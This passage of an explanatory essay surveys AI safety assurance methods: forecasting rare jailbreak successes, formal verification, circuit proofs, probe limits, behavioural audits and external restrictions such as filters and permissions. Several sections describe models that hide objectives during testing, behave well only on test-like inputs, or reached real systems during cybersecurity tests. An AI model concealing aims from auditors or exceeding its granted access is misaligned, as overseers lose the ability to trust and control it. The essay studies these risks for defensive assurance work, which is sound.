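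That is reassuring about drift between releases, but it covers only ordinary ChatGPT use. The sample excluded business customers, outside developers and conversations with attached files, so it sets no limit for them. Attackers are a harder case because they search for inputs that produce the failure, and an average over ordinary users is a poor guide to what they will find. Testing can also miss very rare failures. Williams and colleagues mention a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of 1 million conversations would have about a 10% chance of including one, although a simulation of a billion would include about 100.

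### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A passed test can still carry information about failure. A chatbot might refuse a dangerous request 9,999 times and comply once, so the request has a small probability of succeeding even if a tester sees only refusals. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured this probability for each of a few hundred requests and used the riskiest ones to forecast what would happen with many more. If p is the highest probability among n requests, they found that roughly

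−log p = c × n^(−k)

where c and k are constants fitted to the ten riskiest requests in the test. Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests works once in a million attempts, and the riskiest of 1,000 works once in 10,000. The left-hand side has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by a third with every further tenfold increase, the riskiest of 10,000 requests will work about once in 460 attempts and the riskiest of 100,000 about once in 60. The developers would have grounds for concern without having seen a single failure.

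The researchers tried this on Claude models with requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Using 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast how risky the riskiest of up to 90,000 requests would be. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The same paper shows that risk can build up even when no single request is especially dangerous. For example, if 100,000 requests each have a 1 in 50,000 chance of working, there is about an 86% chance that at least one does.

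These forecasts are extrapolations, not limits. They assume that later requests resemble the tested ones and that the trend continues. Jones and colleagues checked the trend only for increases of up to a thousandfold. A high forecast is a good reason to delay a release, but a low one is much weaker evidence that the release is safe, especially if attackers adapt.

### Proving a property of a network

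Formal verification tries to cover every input in a range, including inputs that nobody would think to test. The user supplies a network, a range of inputs and an exact description of the unsafe outputs. According to *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026), the verifier should return "no" if any input in the range produces an unsafe output, and "yes" otherwise.

The most studied property is local robustness, which means small changes to a particular input can't change the network's answer. For example, a verifier might prove that a network will still read a particular picture of a 7 correctly after any change of up to 2% in each pixel's brightness. Other properties constrain the outputs for a whole range of inputs. A standard example comes from ACAS Xu, a family of small networks designed to stop unmanned aircraft from colliding with other aircraft.

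A fragment of a network shows how a proof can work. Let an input x lie anywhere from −1 to 1, and let two units compute a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, 0.8x). The final score is 0.5 + a − b, and the developer wants to prove that it never falls below zero. On this range a lies between 0 and 1, and b between 0 and 0.8. Taking the worst of each gives 0.5 + 0 − 0.8 = −0.3, so these bounds prove nothing. But a can't be 0 while b is 0.8, because they rise together. The verifier therefore splits the problem:

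- If x is negative, both units give 0 and the score is 0.5.
- If x is zero or more, the score is 0.5 + x − 0.8x = 0.5 + 0.2x, which is at least 0.5.

Two short calculations have now covered infinitely many inputs.

Larger networks need far more cases. Each hidden unit of this type is either on or off, so the loan classifier's 200 hidden units allow up to 2^200 combinations, or about 10^60. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the general problem is NP-complete for such networks, so no known method avoids explosive growth in running time in the worst case. Practical verifiers use bounds to rule out huge numbers of combinations at once, and split the problem into cases only where the bounds are too loose.

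Verification works better than the worst case suggests. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 competing tools. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 sets of problems. In 2026 each tool ran on one rented machine, and the time limits for a set of related problems could total at most six hours. The networks ranged from ACAS Xu to image classifiers such as VGG-16, which has about 138 million weights. The tools can't necessarily settle every question about the networks in the contest, but they should easily be able to handle the loan classifier, which has 12,100 weights. If the lender's claim were false, the verifier could produce an example of an applicant whom the classifier would wrongly refuse,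 giving the developers a new failure to debug.

The bigger limitation is what the tools can prove. A robustness proof covers only one picture and slight variations of it. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), a report from a US National Science Foundation workshop, points out that real disturbances such as rain and fog don't fit simple limits on pixel changes. It also notes that properties that depend on meaning, such as recognising a pedestrian, usually have no exact mathematical form. For language models, it describes strong formal bounds as difficult to achieve in practice.

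Even a successful proof may describe a slightly idealised network, because many verifiers reason about exact numbers, while computers round them. Ladner and colleagues explain that an input very close to the boundary can violate a property when the network is run one way and satisfy it when the network is run another way. Verifiers can also contain bugs, and the contest deducts 150 points for a wrong answer but gives only 10 for a right one. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must produce the input that causes it. The organisers check that input by running the network, but there is no equally quick way to check a claim that no such input exists.

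### Why ordinary code is easier

Proofs about ordinary software have recently become much easier to produce. Earlier projects needed years of expert work, such as the 20 person-years spent verifying seL4, the core of an operating system. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. For example, it proved that test programs built from a library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years, and in some cases fixed them before completing the proof.

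A computer checks every step of these proofs, so nobody has to trust Claude or know how it found them. A network that nobody fully understands can therefore produce firm guarantees about other software.

The method doesn't carry over to Claude's own weights. "No memory errors" means the same thing for every program, so nobody has to define good behaviour first. Code also comes in pieces, so a proof about one function can be used in proofs about the functions that call it. The loan classifier doesn't divide up this way. Developers could prove that the software running the classifier never crashes, but the proof would cover only the multiplying and adding, and would hold even with the 42-month cut-off still in the weights.

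### Joining interpretability and proof

Researchers have started to use verifiers on explanations as well as on networks. They normally check a circuit, the part of a network that supposedly accounts for a behaviour, on a sample of inputs. Hadad and colleagues instead placed a copy of the circuit beside the full network, gave both the same input, and had a verifier check that

difference between the two outputs ≤ δ

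for every input in a region, where δ is a tolerance the user chooses. A second version lets the activations outside the circuit take any value they could have in the region, instead of fixing them at an average. On standard image networks, extremely small changes to the input were enough to break the agreement for circuits found by sampling.

Their paper also has a toy example that complicates ablation. A circuit combines the outputs of three parts, x₂, x₁ and x₁, with "exclusive or". The two copies of x₁ cancel, leaving x₂, which is the right answer. Removing either copy spoils the result, but removing both changes nothing, so a researcher who removes one part at a time will wrongly conclude that both copies are essential. This is the opposite of the error in the loan example with two refusal paths, where removing one part at a time made important parts look useless. Hadad and colleagues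 therefore distinguish several strengths of guarantee that a circuit contains nothing unnecessary.

A circuit proven to stay close to the network's output could help rule out a fault. If the circuit never scores a certain kind of applicant below 0.7, and the network's score is always within 0.1 of the circuit's, then the network never scores them below 0.6. But the verifier has to analyse the whole network and the circuit together to prove the 0.1 bound, so using the circuit saves no work when there is only one property to check. It might save work for a developer checking many properties over the same region. A faithful circuit also reproduces the network's errors, so the guarantee makes a diagnosis more secure but doesn't show whether the behaviour is right.

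*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) makes a more ambitious proposal. Physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without following its molecules, and they use methods called renormalisation to work out which fine details they can drop from a coarser description. The paper calls for similar methods for networks, with limits on how much the dropped details could change the result. This would partly answer Hendrycks and Hiscott's objection that any explanation short enough to use must leave out unusual cases. The explanation would still leave them out, but a developer would know how inaccurate that could make it.

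So far this is a research agenda. Its proponents acknowledge that it may yield only warnings about when details matter, not guarantees, and they have yet to establish what should take the place of distance or energy in a network. Planted triggers suggest another difficulty. One classifier labeled photographs "bullfrog" almost every time they contained a smiley-face patch, which is a fine detail of the image. If rare faults typically depend on such details, the details that are easiest to drop may be the ones that matter most for a safety guarantee.

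### When a probe finds nothing

If a probe trained to detect some piece of information does no better than chance, the model may still have that information. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) proves when an auditor can conclude that the information is absent. If a probe gives different readings for two inputs, the model's activations must differ, but they may also differ when the readings are the same.

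Suppose the activations are (3, 1) for one applicant and (3, 5) for another, and the probe reads only the first number. It gives 3 for both, though the second number distinguishes them. A null result proves that a distinction is absent only if the probe gives different readings for any two different patterns of activations. Most probes reduce thousands of numbers to a single score, so they rarely meet this condition. The theorem is close to common sense, but it sets a clear standard for anyone who offers a failed search as proof of absence. A failed search with many different probes can still make absence more likely.

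Mahran proves a similar result about behaviour. A model that can tell apart everything a weaker model can could, in principle, give exactly the weaker model's answers, so no test of its answers would reveal the difference. The proof shows that such an imitation exists, but not that a real model could work it out. An exact imitation would also have to match the weaker model on every possible input, so the stronger model would do no more harm than the weaker one unless somebody retrained it. A more realistic danger is a model that behaves well only on inputs that look like tests, and a test that is harder to recognise might catch that.

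### Safety claims that behaviour can't settle

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) examines 21 laws, guidelines and similar documents, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB-53. It argues that these increasingly ask developers for evidence of properties such as the absence of hidden objectives, while auditors mostly have behavioural tests. A model that hides an objective during testing produces the same test results as a model that never had one, so passing the tests doesn't rule out a hidden objective.

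They accept behavioural tests as sufficient for showing that a capability exists and for setting limits on bias. For claims that something is absent, they want developers to add evidence from inside the model: a probe, an experiment that replaces activations, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. An outside verifier would repeat each experiment.

This probably wouldn't close the gap. The trial Seth and Sankarapu propose covers claims that a model reliably does something in a given context, such as refusing to help with biological weapons. It doesn't cover an objective that nobody has thought of, and Mahran's result applies to their probes too. They recognise that internal evidence could prove as fragile as behavioural evidence. If the trial can't make internal evidence reproducible, they say, governments should narrow the claims they ask developers to support.

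Defenders of behavioural testing can point to aviation and medical devices, where regulators act on probabilities without demanding proof. Seth and Sankarapu answer that engineers understand how aircraft fail and that physics limits the conditions they fly in, which isn't yet true of advanced AI. A better reply is that the developer should have to show only that the model can't carry out certain actions, which leaves open whether it has a hidden objective. Researchers on "AI control" take this approach, designing safeguards around a model so that the risk stays limited even if the model has bad aims. Seth and Sankarapu object that such a limit holds only while the safeguards do, and that legal texts often concern the model itself. They may be right about the law, but anyone mainly concerned with preventing harm has good reason to prefer a limit on actions, because ordinary code can enforce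 it.

### Restricting a model from outside

The lender could guarantee its claim about approvals by adding one line of ordinary code after the classifier:

`if months_in_job >= 24 and debts == 0 and income > minimum: approve`

The line overrides the network, so nobody in that range is refused. The lender doesn't need to diagnose the fault, and the guarantee still holds after the network is retrained. But the line also overrides the network when a refusal would be justified, such as when an application shows signs of forgery. It also doesn't help the woman who first complained, because her few debts put her outside that range.

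Language models can be restricted in a similar way. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) describes "shield layers" that give zero probability to any output that would break a rule, for example to keep a model's output within a set grammar. The web agent that invented buttons could use such a layer. Suppose it gives a probability of 70% to typing in a search box that doesn't exist, 20% to clicking "Shop" and 10% to clicking "Help". If the layer rules out the search box, the agent will choose "Shop" two-thirds of the time and "Help" one-third.

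These guarantees are exact because software can recognise the forbidden output exactly. Google, for example, could block specific labels in its Photos app, although this removed a feature. No exact rule identifies harmful advice. Developers can train a second model to filter it, but that model also makes errors. Suppose 100,000 of a chatbot's billion answers are harmful, and a filter catches 99% of those while wrongly blocking 1% of the rest. The filter lets through about 1,000 harmful answers and blocks about 10 million harmless ones. Adding a second filter helps only if it catches something the first one misses. Mahran proves more generally that adding a monitor to a group improves what the group can distinguish only if the new monitor separates two inputs that none of the others can.

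Restricted permissions limit what an output can do. An agent with no access to a payment system can't send money, whatever its weights contain. Ordinary software enforces the restriction, so developers could in principle use proofs like those in Anthropic's project to check parts of it. They also have to set it up correctly, and somebody failed to do so in the cybersecurity tests that let Claude models reach real systems. Even a restriction that works also blocks useful actions, since an agent that can't send money can't pay a bill. Participants in the *Science of Safe AI* workshop also worried that designing too strictly for the worst case could make a system so cautious that it becomes less safe. For example, a car that brakes hard for every shadow is more likely to be hit from behind.

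Filters and permissions usually act on one output at a time, so they can't block a bias that appears only across many decisions. A lender could force the approval rates of two groups to match, but it would have to choose that measure of fairness over others.
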